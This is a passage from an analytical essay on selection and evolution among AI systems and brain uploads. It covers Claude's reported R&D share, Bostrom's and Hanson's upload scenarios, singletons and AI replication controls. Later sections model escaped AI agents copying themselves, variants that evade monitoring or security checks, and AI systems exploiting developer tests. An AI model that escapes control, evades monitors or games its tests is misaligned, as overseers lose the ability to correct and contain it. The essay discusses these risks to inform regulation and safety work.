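凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, that bias could affect both steps. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own staff's, which would allow a better check.

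The index also measures work, not decisions. If Claude wrote all the code for a new model after people had chosen its data, size and purpose, it would have little influence on Q in Harris's model. But an AI system that did only 5% of the work might have a large influence if that work was choosing the training data.

Human checking still limits speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing code has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of it. If people's part of a project takes 10% of the original time and AI reduces the rest to nothing, the project becomes only ten times as fast. In September, OpenAI reported that its efforts to automate research had produced systems that could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days, under human direction, while people still set the priorities. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in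 *From AGI to ASI*, think the automation of AI research has only just begun and say that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down.

### Whether the model fits

Harris's model describes AI development only if differences between today's AI systems cause differences between their successors. If a company would produce much the same new model whichever assistant its engineers used, the assistants are tools and Q belongs to the engineers. One could test this by repeatedly giving two AI systems the same starting model and instructions, then checking whether their successors differ consistently. Neither the 26% figure nor the share of code that Claude writes measures this effect.

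Successors would also need a single parent. Harris acknowledges that his tree leaves out merged programs and partial reuse of earlier systems, both of which are common in software. A laboratory may train a new model on text from several older ones, so it is unclear which line the new model belongs to. Self-modifying coding agents fit the tree better, because each new agent starts as an edited copy of one earlier agent. But Gong and colleagues point out that many current systems change the agent's memory, skills or tools while keeping the same procedure for making further changes. Such systems can inherit improvements without getting better at designing their successors.

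The result that fitness approaches its highest value requires a stronger assumption, that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever. This is a more demanding form of premise 3, that conditions last long enough. In the general model, a copy counts as a new program and can have a different fitness from the original, so the model can represent a change in demand. η-locking rules this out. Companies keep the weights of old models, but a stored file that nobody runs leaves no descendants, and people stop using a model once a better or cheaper one appears.

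Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, competition and alliances between lines, and the ways people and AI respond to each other. Programs in the model also can't change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Real developers change their tests when they find that AI systems have learned to exploit them, which can turn a successful trait into a disadvantage within one generation. If AI systems took over the evaluation as well, people would no longer control fitness, which the model assumes they do. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where people keep control of the direction while AI does more of the work. Harris's model has a similar division of labour but doesn't show whether people could maintain it.

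## Whether uploaded minds would undergo selection

In Harris's model, people decide how many successors each program gets. An uploaded mind is a computer emulation of a person's brain. It might decide for itself how many successors to have, because it would combine a person's wishes and judgement with a program's ability to multiply. Bostrom describes the usual proposal for making an upload, in which technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them. Software would then map every neuron, its connections and their strengths, and a powerful computer would run the map as a working model.

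*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that generate them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Copies of an emulation would therefore inherit parts of a person that never appeared in anything she wrote.

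### How far brain emulation has come

Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring and a computer model that fits both. The table shows progress in recording and mapping, mostly according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts for flies and humans come from Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), a report on a map of a male fly's nervous system that the journal Cell published on 3 September 2026.

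| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to single connections | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Whole nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Small local samples |

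Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempt covered about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

That price may keep falling. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 estimate that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain would need $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have brought the cost of correction down to about the cost of imaging. A wiring map leaves out much of the chemistry that determines how each neuron responds, and nobody knows how much of that chemistry an emulation would need.

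In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing model of its body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons as commands such as "walk forward" or "groom", which the body model carried out using programs it already contained. A short script with rules like "if dust, groom" would have produced much the same video.

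Researchers at the University of Washington made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network between the two until the fly walked. Walking is therefore weak evidence that a brain model works like a fly's brain, although the paper's reviewers noted that a worm's circuits also produce rhythms, which may have helped the fly walk.

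After the new fly map came out, hobbyists connected models based on it to video games. Infobae reports that the model playing Doom had not learned to survive after thousands of rounds. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how such demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

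All the arguments about selection among uploads therefore apply only if someone eventually builds faithful emulations of people and these become cheap enough to run in large numbers.

### Where variation would come from

If uploads existed, they would meet Lewontin's condition of heritability more fully than any animal does. A child inherits half of each parent's genes and none of their memories, while a new copy of an upload would start with all of the original's skills, memories and habits. Uploads would probably also reproduce at different rates, since some would want more copies than others or could afford to run more.

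It is less certain that uploaded minds would vary. Bostrom points out that software could check each copy against the original several times before running it, which would remove nearly all random errors. If every upload came from one person and never changed, there would be nothing to select. But he also lists ways differences could arise without copying errors, and the people who upload would differ from the start.

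Selection could act on differences that already exist among the first people uploaded. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could. If 1,000 people uploaded and ten of them wanted as many copies as possible, copies of those ten could soon outnumber the other 990.

Learning would add further differences. Suppose an uploaded accountant makes two copies of herself, and one works for a year in a bank while the other works in a hospital. The two would then have different skills and perhaps different opinions, which any copies they made would inherit. Uploads might also edit themselves, for example to concentrate for longer, and several such changes together could have effects that nobody predicted.

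Finally, minds might exchange modules, parts that perform one function such as arithmetic or language. Lines of descent would then be less distinct, since an upload could have one person's memories and another's language module. Selection might then act on modules as well as on minds. A language module could spread to a million uploads even if the line of the person it came from had died out.

### Copying and wages

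In *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson worked out what cheap copying would do to wages. Shulman (2010) summarises the argument in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. Running another copy of an upload is profitable as long as the copy can earn more than its hardware costs to rent. Suppose the hardware costs $5 an hour and the upload earns $50. Each extra copy then makes a profit of $45 an hour, so people keep adding copies. The growing supply of workers lowers wages, and the demand for hardware raises its price, until wages and hardware rent are both, say, $10 an hour. An upload then earns just enough to keep running, and most human workers would earn too little to live on.

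Small differences in ability would then matter far more than they do among human workers. If other uploads earn $10 an hour, a line that is 5% more productive earns $10.50 and can pay up to that much for hardware. If it bids the price up to $10.40, the others can't afford to run. An employer who can hire any number of copies of the best programmer also has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects copies of a few originals to do most of the work. There would probably be more than one original, because a good programmer may be a poor salesman.

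Selection among uploads can't begin until an upload earns more than it costs to run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron needs 15–30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a human brain would need 1,300–2,600 terabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the largest AI chips of 2025. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, one copy would cost more than $13,000 an hour to run.

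For wages to fall, uploads would also have to agree to have copies that earn so little. In *Superintelligence 18*, a page from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant thought it would be easy to find people who would agree, since some wouldn't identify with their copies or care much what happened to them. Selection would then favor willingness to have poor copies, because people who refused would have few copies or none.

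Another participant argued that poor uploads needn't suffer as poor people do, because they would not be hungry, cold or ill, and their virtual surroundings could look luxurious. A critic replied that competition would eliminate uploads that cared about such comforts if the comforts distracted them from work.

### Groups of loyal copies

Shulman argues that competition would also favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Their main advantage would be the freedom to delete members. A group could save a worker's state when she is rested and alert, run a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards.

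A group of uploads could get more work from the same hardware by always running fresh copies. If an ordinary upload works 12 hours a day at an average of 80% of its best rate, it does the equivalent of 9.6 hours at its best. Fresh copies running all day would do 24 such hours, or 2.5 times as much. Groups could also train thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best one and delete the others. Copies of a thoroughly tested state would begin with its loyalties, so the group could trust them, provided it replaced them before experience changed their values.

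Selection could favor a readiness to accept deletion, even though deleted copies leave no descendants, because the group makes its next worker from the saved state and not from the tired copy. Similarly, an animal's skin cells die, but its line continues through eggs and sperm. The fitness of the saved state depends on how many copies the group runs from it, and a state whose copies accept deletion is more useful to the group.

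Some people already hold views that would make them willing to be deleted and restarted from a copy. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see being deleted and restarted from last night's copy as no worse than forgetting the day's events. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

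Regulation might not prevent such groups from spreading. If they made one country's economy grow much faster, other countries would have to allow them too or fall behind. Shulman also imagines a war in which the attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. Ordinary individuals would fear this, but a group that could double its numbers every month could replace its losses in a little over three months.

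The argument works best for short, self-contained tasks. A negotiator has to remember what the other side said last week, so she can't start every morning from the same saved state. Her group would have to save new states as she learned, and her loyalty could change with each one.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom's scenarios concern what selection might remove from minds. In his Mindless Outsourcers scenario, uploads can rent modules from other minds or from companies. An upload might drop its own ability to do arithmetic and rent a module when it needs one. If this cuts its running cost by 2%, it can support about 2% more copies on the same income. It might then rent modules for language and, finally, for making its decisions. More efficient competitors would gradually displace uploads that kept these abilities. The most efficient arrangement might be a network of modules in which nothing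 is conscious.

Bostrom fears that an advanced and wealthy civilisation might contain nobody who could benefit from it. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala compares this outcome with RNA in a test tube. In one of Spiegelman's experiments, viral RNA shrank from 4,500 building blocks to 220 in 74 generations, because it no longer needed the parts that let it infect cells, and shorter strands copied faster. The comparison is imperfect, because selection in the test tube favored only copying, while customers would still pay for arithmetic and language. These abilities would survive in rented modules, but the person who once combined them in one mind might not survive.

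In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, uploads stay conscious but give up everything that doesn't help them compete. Bostrom says the losses could include humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because the enjoyment was useful to their ancestors, but he sees no guarantee that it will stay useful, since uploads that do dull work continuously might leave more copies of themselves.

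Such work wouldn't necessarily feel dull to the minds that did it. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom's book suggests that selection would probably favour uploads that like working, and that happiness might help them work harder. If so, the main loss would be variety. In a passage quoted on the same page, Hanson advises people to study the lives of such descendants closely before rejecting them, as parents should before disowning a child. He points out that foragers criticised the lives of farmers, and farmers criticised those of industrial workers. This is a reasonable reply to the All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, but it doesn't work for the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, because unconscious modules would have no point of view to study.

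### What a 10% difference would do

Suppose uploads that never rest double their numbers once a month, while those that take some leisure double 0.9 times. The ratio of the first group to the second then grows each month by a factor of

2¹ / 2^0.9 = 2^0.1 ≈ 1.072

If the tireless group starts as 1% of the population, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1 before the groups are equal in size. This takes log₂ 99 / 0.1, or about 66 months. The tireless group would make up 9% of the population after 33 months and 99% after 133.

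Neither group could grow this fast for so long. If the population began with a million uploads and each needed 1 kg of hardware, after 66 months the hardware would weigh about a quarter as much as the Earth. Bostrom notes that even if uploads spread through space at the speed of light, their resources would grow only with the square of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

Once all the hardware is in use, the tireless group could keep gaining at a similar rate by displacing other uploads, provided that uploads must keep bidding for machines. If every upload permanently owns the machine it runs on, the groups' shares stop changing at that point. If that point came after 20 months, the tireless group would still have only about 4%.

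Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being outcompeted. Minds that value leisure and consciousness, which he calls eudaemonic agents, might lose their resources and die out. Or they might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. In the example, rivals would make up half of the population after 66 months of unlimited growth, but the group that takes leisure would still be vastly larger than at the start.

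Bostrom thinks that even a falling share for eudaemonic agents would be a disaster, because other minds would use up space, energy and matter that these agents could have used better. He also doubts that a shrinking minority could defend its property for long. His judgement about lost resources rests on comparing the value of different lives. The minority's survival would depend mostly on how secure its property is.

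Premise 3 requires the conditions to last until selection has had its effect, and they might not last even 66 months. An economy that grew along with these uploads would double about 60 times in that period, as many times as it would in about 1,400 years at 3% annual growth. If technology and customs changed as much with each doubling as they do today, the advantage of never resting might disappear long before the groups were equal.

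### Play and art as costly signals

People and animals spend effort on things with no obvious use. Biologists explain some of these as costly signals, displays that are hard to fake and so reveal a quality that others can't see directly. A peacock with a large tail must be healthy enough to grow and carry it. Bostrom considers whether humour, music and play could survive among uploads as costly signals, and gives several reasons to doubt it.

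Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. They might also have less wasteful ways to prove their qualities. Bank lenders already rely more on account statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect an upload's software directly. The signals that survived might also not be worth having. Bostrom mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

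Loyalty and originality are harder for an auditor to measure than typing speed or accuracy, so some uploads might still judge one another by their jokes or stories. This would preserve humour only if joking well required the qualities being judged and no easier test for them appeared. Bostrom accepts that such signals are hard to rule out.

### What could slow or redirect selection

Bostrom recognises that outsourcing may be less efficient than his scenario assumes. A module for mathematics might work well only with the language module that developed alongside it, and both might depend on the part of the mind that makes decisions. The most efficient unit could then be about as complex as a human mind. Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to employ an accountant or buy the service, because finding and instructing an outsider takes time and money. But this would protect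 only the size and general design of minds, and a human-sized mind could still work without leisure.

The law could limit the advantage of having many copies. A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested treating a person and all their copies as one citizen, with a single vote and a fixed basic income. Anyone could make copies but would have to support them from the shared income, so no one else would become poorer. Critics asked who would protect members of such a group from one another, and when a copy that had changed could leave the group.

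Even if the law worked, most minds might still be poor. Suppose 99 citizens each run one copy and the hundredth runs 10,000 on the same income. The hundredth citizen holds 1% of the wealth, but about 99% of all minds are its copies, each with a ten-thousandth of what each of the other 99 minds has.

Slow selection would also give people time to respond. At the example's growth rates, a new type starting at 0.01% of the population would take more than five years to reach 1%. If its harmful trait were easy to see, others could act while it was still rare. The loss of consciousness might be much harder to notice, since an unconscious system could still talk about its feelings if its customers or friends expected it to.

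Owners could also decide which uploads to copy. If companies owned the files, selection would work as it does in animal breeding and favour whatever traits the companies wanted. *Superintelligence 18* notes that such minds might live much like slaves and that selection might make them content to do so.

An upload that owned itself would control its own selective breeding. It could refuse to copy any version that had lost its love of music, and its line might keep that trait indefinitely if it had secure property. If it had to rent its hardware in the market Hanson describes, it could keep the trait only as long as it could match what its competitors were willing to pay.

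## Whether selection could be stopped or steered

An upload that refused all profitable changes to itself would lose ground to competitors that accepted such changes, so individual refusal can't stop selection. Bostrom sees only two solutions. People could prevent unwanted variants from arising, or change the conditions of success so that eudaemonic agents, the minds that value leisure and consciousness, do well. He argues that fitness alone doesn't justify letting the fittest minds win, since a plague that killed every mammal would also have proved fitter.

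### Preventing unwanted variants

Technology could stop nearly all random mutation. Bostrom suggests checking copies of uploads before running them. He also suggests encrypting the instructions of self-copying machines, so that almost any random change would destroy a machine instead of altering it. Parents could screen embryos for new mutations, and cloning would avoid the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction.

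But uploads could also change by learning, editing themselves or exchanging modules. To rule out every harmful result, a society would have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and social reform, and Bostrom thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself. Even these bans would fail if some of the first uploads already wanted as many copies of themselves as possible, and he sees no ethical way to remove such people from the population. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

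He also suggests safety pacts. Before editing itself, an upload could give a trusted agent, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the original would have disapproved. This would protect uploads that fear losing their values, but uploads that want to drop their values would not sign up.

### Taxing one type and subsidising another

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect who leaves descendants, and Bostrom's second option is to adjust them deliberately. The way a society is organised partly determines which types are strong, so he denies that this would mean helping the weak. Favouring eudaemonic agents also wouldn't require getting rid of every other kind. Robots without consciousness might increase total wealth so much that eudaemonic agents ended up with more resources, even if their share fell.

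His example is outsourcing, in which uploads rent mental abilities instead of keeping their own. A ban would rule out the most efficient way to do many tasks, so he prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their abilities. Suppose a complete mind costs $10 an hour to run and an outsourcer costs $9.80. A tax and subsidy totalling 20 cents would cancel the outsourcer's advantage. If half of all uploads outsource, a 10-cent tax pays for a 10-cent subsidy, and if 90% do, a 2-cent tax pays for an 18-cent subsidy. Uploads would still outsource where it saved them more than 20 cents an hour, so the most useful outsourcing would continue.

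Officials would have to adjust the policy as technology improved. If better modules cut the outsourcer's cost to $9.70, the same tax and subsidy would leave it 10 cents ahead, and selection would favour outsourcing again. Officials would also have to know which minds qualify for the subsidy. An unconscious system that passed for a conscious one could collect it, so the policy would favour good imitations of consciousness. Harris's suggestion of automatic tests without human judgement doesn't solve this, since nobody has an objective test for consciousness.

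### Three doubts about markets

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value eudaemonic lives would pay enough for them without a subsidy.

Property may not be secure. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize wealth in a coup, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover the parts of space that nobody owns yet.

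Values may also change over time. If 0.1% of eudaemonic agents lose their values in each generation and no other agents acquire them, 37% remain after 1,000 generations and less than 1% after 5,000. This would happen even if eudaemonic and other agents were equally fit.

Finally, the survival of eudaemonic minds is a public good, which people can enjoy without paying. Suppose securing it costs $10 million and is worth $100 to each of a million people. They would all gain if each paid $10, but no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so many people may pay nothing. This problem is less serious if wealth is concentrated, because one rich person who cared enough could pay the whole cost.

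### The singleton argument

A government could tax and subsidise minds in its own territory, but Bostrom argues that selection would then reappear among governments:

1. A policy that favours eudaemonic minds makes a country less productive.
2. Rival powers that put productivity first therefore grow faster.
3. Countries with the policy lose influence, die out or give it up, perhaps early if they expect to lose.
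4. Only a power without rivals can keep the policy permanently.

Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

The first step fails if the valued traits are a competitive advantage, so the argument applies only to traits that are a disadvantage. If happy uploads worked better, for example, countries would have reason to protect happiness without any central power.

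The third step also needs more than slower growth. Suppose two economies start at equal size and a policy reduces one country's growth rate by 2%. After its rival has doubled 20 times, growing about a million-fold, the country with the policy still has 43% of the combined total. If the policy reduces its growth rate by 10%, the country has 20%. If growth then stops because resources have run out, the country is smaller than its rival but still exists. To eliminate it, the rival must be able to take its resources, which depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Bostrom is right that this could happen quickly among uploads, since 20 doublings take less than two years at one doubling a month.

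Bostrom doubts that war would necessarily wipe out eudaemonic agents. Each side would probably include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and coalitions would bargain for the support of uncommitted agents. If mind-scanning let agents prove they were permanently committed to an alliance, the eudaemonic members of the winning coalition might be safe for good. He regards that coalition as a kind of singleton and argues that people could create a singleton by agreement and avoid the war.

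His definition of a singleton is very broad. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce, and it might interfere very little in daily life. Almost any arrangement that reliably stopped powers from undercutting one another would qualify, so the fourth step is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore supports worldwide coordination much better than it supports any particular world government.

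Bostrom thinks a singleton is plausible because better surveillance and lie detection could make agreements easier to check, and because political units have tended to grow over history. That trend has had large reversals. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up.

A singleton would also have to stay united as it spread through space. Bostrom suggests giving every group of colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on. Checks would get stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. But defections could still accumulate if the number of colonies kept growing. Suppose each colony founds two more, and each new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of defecting. After 20 generations, they will have founded about two million colonies, of which about two will have defected.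 To keep the expected number of defections from growing without limit, the chance of defection must fall by more than half in each generation.

### The risk of permanent oppression

Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. This risk is hard to separate from the benefits, because a singleton can control selection only if it has no outside rivals and no one inside can overthrow its constitution. Both conditions would also protect a tyrant. Today an oppressive government can lose a war, or its citizens can flee to another country, but neither would be possible under a singleton.

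Even a well-meaning singleton could subsidise the wrong traits, and there would be no independent society doing better to reveal the mistake. Bostrom answers part of this worry by noting that a singleton could allow experiments because it could step in if they went badly. But that requires rulers who can recognise a bad result and want to correct it. Bostrom says nobody knows whether his bleak scenarios are the default outcome. Even if only a singleton could prevent them, he considers which policies make sense today a separate question, so he doesn't conclude that people should try to build one now.

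### Preserving values by error correction

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that values need not change over time. In their view, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to perfectly store a detailed description of almost any set of values. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

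Digital storage can be this reliable because computers can compare several copies and restore any that differ. Suppose a stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks. With a majority vote, the chance of a wrong result is about 3 in a million for three copies and about 1 in 100 million for five. Storing the copies far apart also protects them from fires and local wars.

An institution is harder to preserve than a file. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing in any given year must be no more than about 1 in 10 million. Finnveden and colleagues think institutions run by AGI could be stable enough that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would interrupt them.

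Error correction can bring the second term of the Price equation, change during transmission, close to zero. It doesn't affect the first term, which depends on who leaves more descendants. It would therefore solve Bostrom's problem of values fading over generations, but it wouldn't protect eudaemonic agents from more successful rivals. It would preserve the values of a tyrant or a ruthless competitor just as well.

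*Increasingly bizarre typos?* points out another limit, that the concept of an error is vague for minds like ours. If an upload that values honesty learns to tell white lies, comparing it with its original file will show that it has changed, but someone still has to decide whether it has become corrupt or more considerate.

### Whether agents with good values can compete

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that evolution need not favour selfishness. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to survive, gather resources and defend itself as one that wants to fill it with its own copies. It would put off making people happy if doing so sooner would let a rival take everything.

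Animals don't behave this way, Christiano argues, because they can't plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution has to give them immediate drives to eat and reproduce. Humans also pass their values on to their children very imperfectly. Foundations have a similar problem, since each new group of staff brings its own values. If machines could plan far ahead and copy their values exactly, selection would no longer favour some values over others for these reasons.

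Christiano expects selection to favour patience instead. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 5% a year. One spends most of the return, so her fortune grows by 1% a year, while the other's grows by 4%. After a century, the second has about 19 times as much as the first. Christiano thinks that in the long run most influence will belong to those who cared about the distant future, and that their values will probably be fairly close to his own. He also thinks altruists might produce most of the value in the world with only 1% of its resources.

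*Should we expect the future to be good* disputes every stage of this argument. Fanatics can be patient too, and even without them, people with good values might not gain the most influence or use it successfully. Patience also has a drawback in Bostrom's scenarios, because an upload that gives up music and friendship for 1,000 years to enjoy them later lives much as its joyless competitors do in the meantime.

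Hanson expects selection to favour concern for reproduction itself. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that people who put other goals first must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. If someone builds a useful bridge but has fewer descendants as a result, they help civilisation now, but fewer people in the future will be inclined to do the same. He and Christiano both expect agents that act with the long run in mind to predominate eventually. They disagree about whether agents that want descendants for their own sake do better than agents that want them as a means to something else.

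In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes workers from the values they serve. Parents who hire a guard don't have to be good at guarding to keep their children safe. Similarly, human values might compete even if AI did every job better than humans, as long as the AI served those values.

Christiano's argument that good agents can copy whatever strategy works for others is now known as the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian could gather resources the same way as a machine that only wants paper clips, and differ only in how it uses them. Carlsmith's main counterexample is agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts have no reason to save anything for later, so they may be willing to burn resources that a utilitarian and a paper-clip maker would both keep.

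He lists further disadvantages that good agents might have:

- they may refuse to lie or steal;
- the most competitive strategy may involve suffering that they want to prevent;
- they may have fragile humans to protect;
- they may spend more on reflection, or on making sure that their successors share their values.

The success of liberal societies offers some hope, but Carlsmith thinks a century or so of evidence is too little to show which political systems would win under all future conditions.

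### The race to settle space

The advantage of burning resources could be greatest in space. Carlsmith summarises Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) as describing a race to settle as much of the universe as possible, in which everyone wastes resources to go faster. They would all be better off if they agreed to slow down, but locusts would have no reason to agree because they don't mind the waste.

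Carlsmith imagines locusts burning a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a ship travelling at half the speed of light would take about 5 million years to get there, and one going 1% faster would arrive about 50,000 years earlier. If the first group to arrive could keep everything, patience wouldn't help a slower group.

Two physical limits could make such waste less useful. If ships can easily reach almost the speed of light, burning more fuel adds very little speed. If defence is easier than attack, groups that stop to use a galaxy can at least keep it. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought serious countermeasures would be needed if defence were not easy enough. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people claim that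 defenders would have the advantage in space.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay large-scale settlement until it knew how to control its colonies. The singleton would have to exist before the first ships left, because ships sent later might never catch them. The argument for a singleton is therefore stronger for space than for competition on Earth, where a country that falls behind can still copy its rivals or join an alliance.

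### Restricting how AI systems replicate

Proposals for today's AI apply similar ideas on a smaller scale. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned about AI that can evolve, recommend controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception is a disadvantage. The last of these resembles Bostrom's tax and subsidy.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes a proposal to make human control of AI reproduction centralised, absolute and complete, because imperfect control selects for variants that can escape it. But complete control is probably no longer possible for models whose weights anyone can download. Even a registry that covered 99.9% of the 1.86 million models in the Hugging Face study would miss about 1,900. One country's rules also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, so rivalry between countries could weaken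 control.

Partial control could still reduce the risk considerably. Suppose each copy of an escaped agent makes 0.9 copies on average, and one copy in 10,000 is a variant that can sustain a population. The escape then leads to an average of about nine further copies, with roughly a 9 in 10,000 chance that one is such a variant. If monitoring reduces the average per copy to 0.5, the escape leads to an average of one further copy, and the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The benefit would be smaller if copies that evade monitoring were common or multiplied faster than the rest.

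Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, support early regulation with the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under that principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They go further and want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Cost still matters under the principle, though. Recording where each model came from would be fairly cheap, while absolute control over copying would end freely downloadable models.

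### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to adopt their five-part check of whether an AI system could become a lineage. They argue that existing frameworks, which focus on matters such as intended use, capability and human oversight, don't identify when a single system becomes a population of persistent, changing agents.

They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and adapters (small sets of weights added to an existing model). The records would also cover the reward models used in training and the settings under which each agent runs. Before release, an agent would have to meet several conditions:

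- it cannot obtain cloud computers on its own;
- it cannot deploy itself without supervision;
- each version has a digital signature that someone can revoke;
- it runs in a restricted environment, with independent logs of its riskiest actions;
- it passes shutdown tests set in advance, including in unfamiliar conditions.

Rana and Singh want audit standards based on these conditions but do not name an agency to enforce them. The last column of the table lists who might be best placed to enforce each measure.

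| Measure | What someone would have to measure | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled replication | Number of copies, and who authorised them | National regulators under an international agreement, with help from cloud companies |
| Variants treated as genetic material | Which earlier versions each variant came from | Developers, with outside auditors checking their records |
| Changed selection pressures | Whether deceptive variants get copied less than honest ones | Companies and regulators that set tests and release rules |
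| Release thresholds | Whether an agent can get computers, deploy itself or resist shutdown | Regulators or licensed auditors |

Most of Rana and Singh's thresholds are yes-or-no rules, which are easier to audit than a general judgement about danger but don't set a limit on how much inherited variation is acceptable. Auditors could also test agents in a closed network and measure how many further copies each copy makes on average. A result well below one would be reassuring, though a short test could miss a rare variant that copies itself more successfully.

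Developers could sign each approved version of an agent, and cloud companies could refuse to run any version that was unsigned or revoked. This would work only on computers that check signatures, and someone with a private computer could skip the check. If escaped agents could still reproduce on computers without the check, selection would favour the variants that were best at finding those computers.

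Lineage records could also help after a failure. If an agent turned out to have a stored method for evading security checks, investigators could use the records to find its descendants and test each one. Deleting only the original agent would leave the method in any descendants that had inherited it.

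## Why the short record makes predictions hard to test

Lineage records kept for enough generations could also show whether selection is changing a population of AI agents. A type with a 1% advantage needs 924 generations to grow from 1% of a population to 99%, which can take months or millennia depending on what is reproducing.

| What reproduces | Length of a generation | 924 generations |
|---|---|---|
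| Humans | 28 years | 26,000 years |
| Medium ground finches | 4.5 years | 4,200 years |
| AI models, with a new version every six months | 6 months | 462 years |
| A program copied daily | 1 day | 2.5 years |
| Laboratory bacteria | 3.6 hours | 139 days |

A human gene variant with a selection coefficient of 0.01 takes 11 generations, or about 300 years, to rise from 10% to 11% in frequency. The Framingham study has covered fewer than three generations. Ancient DNA goes back much further, but it shows only what has already happened.

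### How many people it would take

Suppose researchers sample a population today and again in 300 years. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each sample must then contain about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

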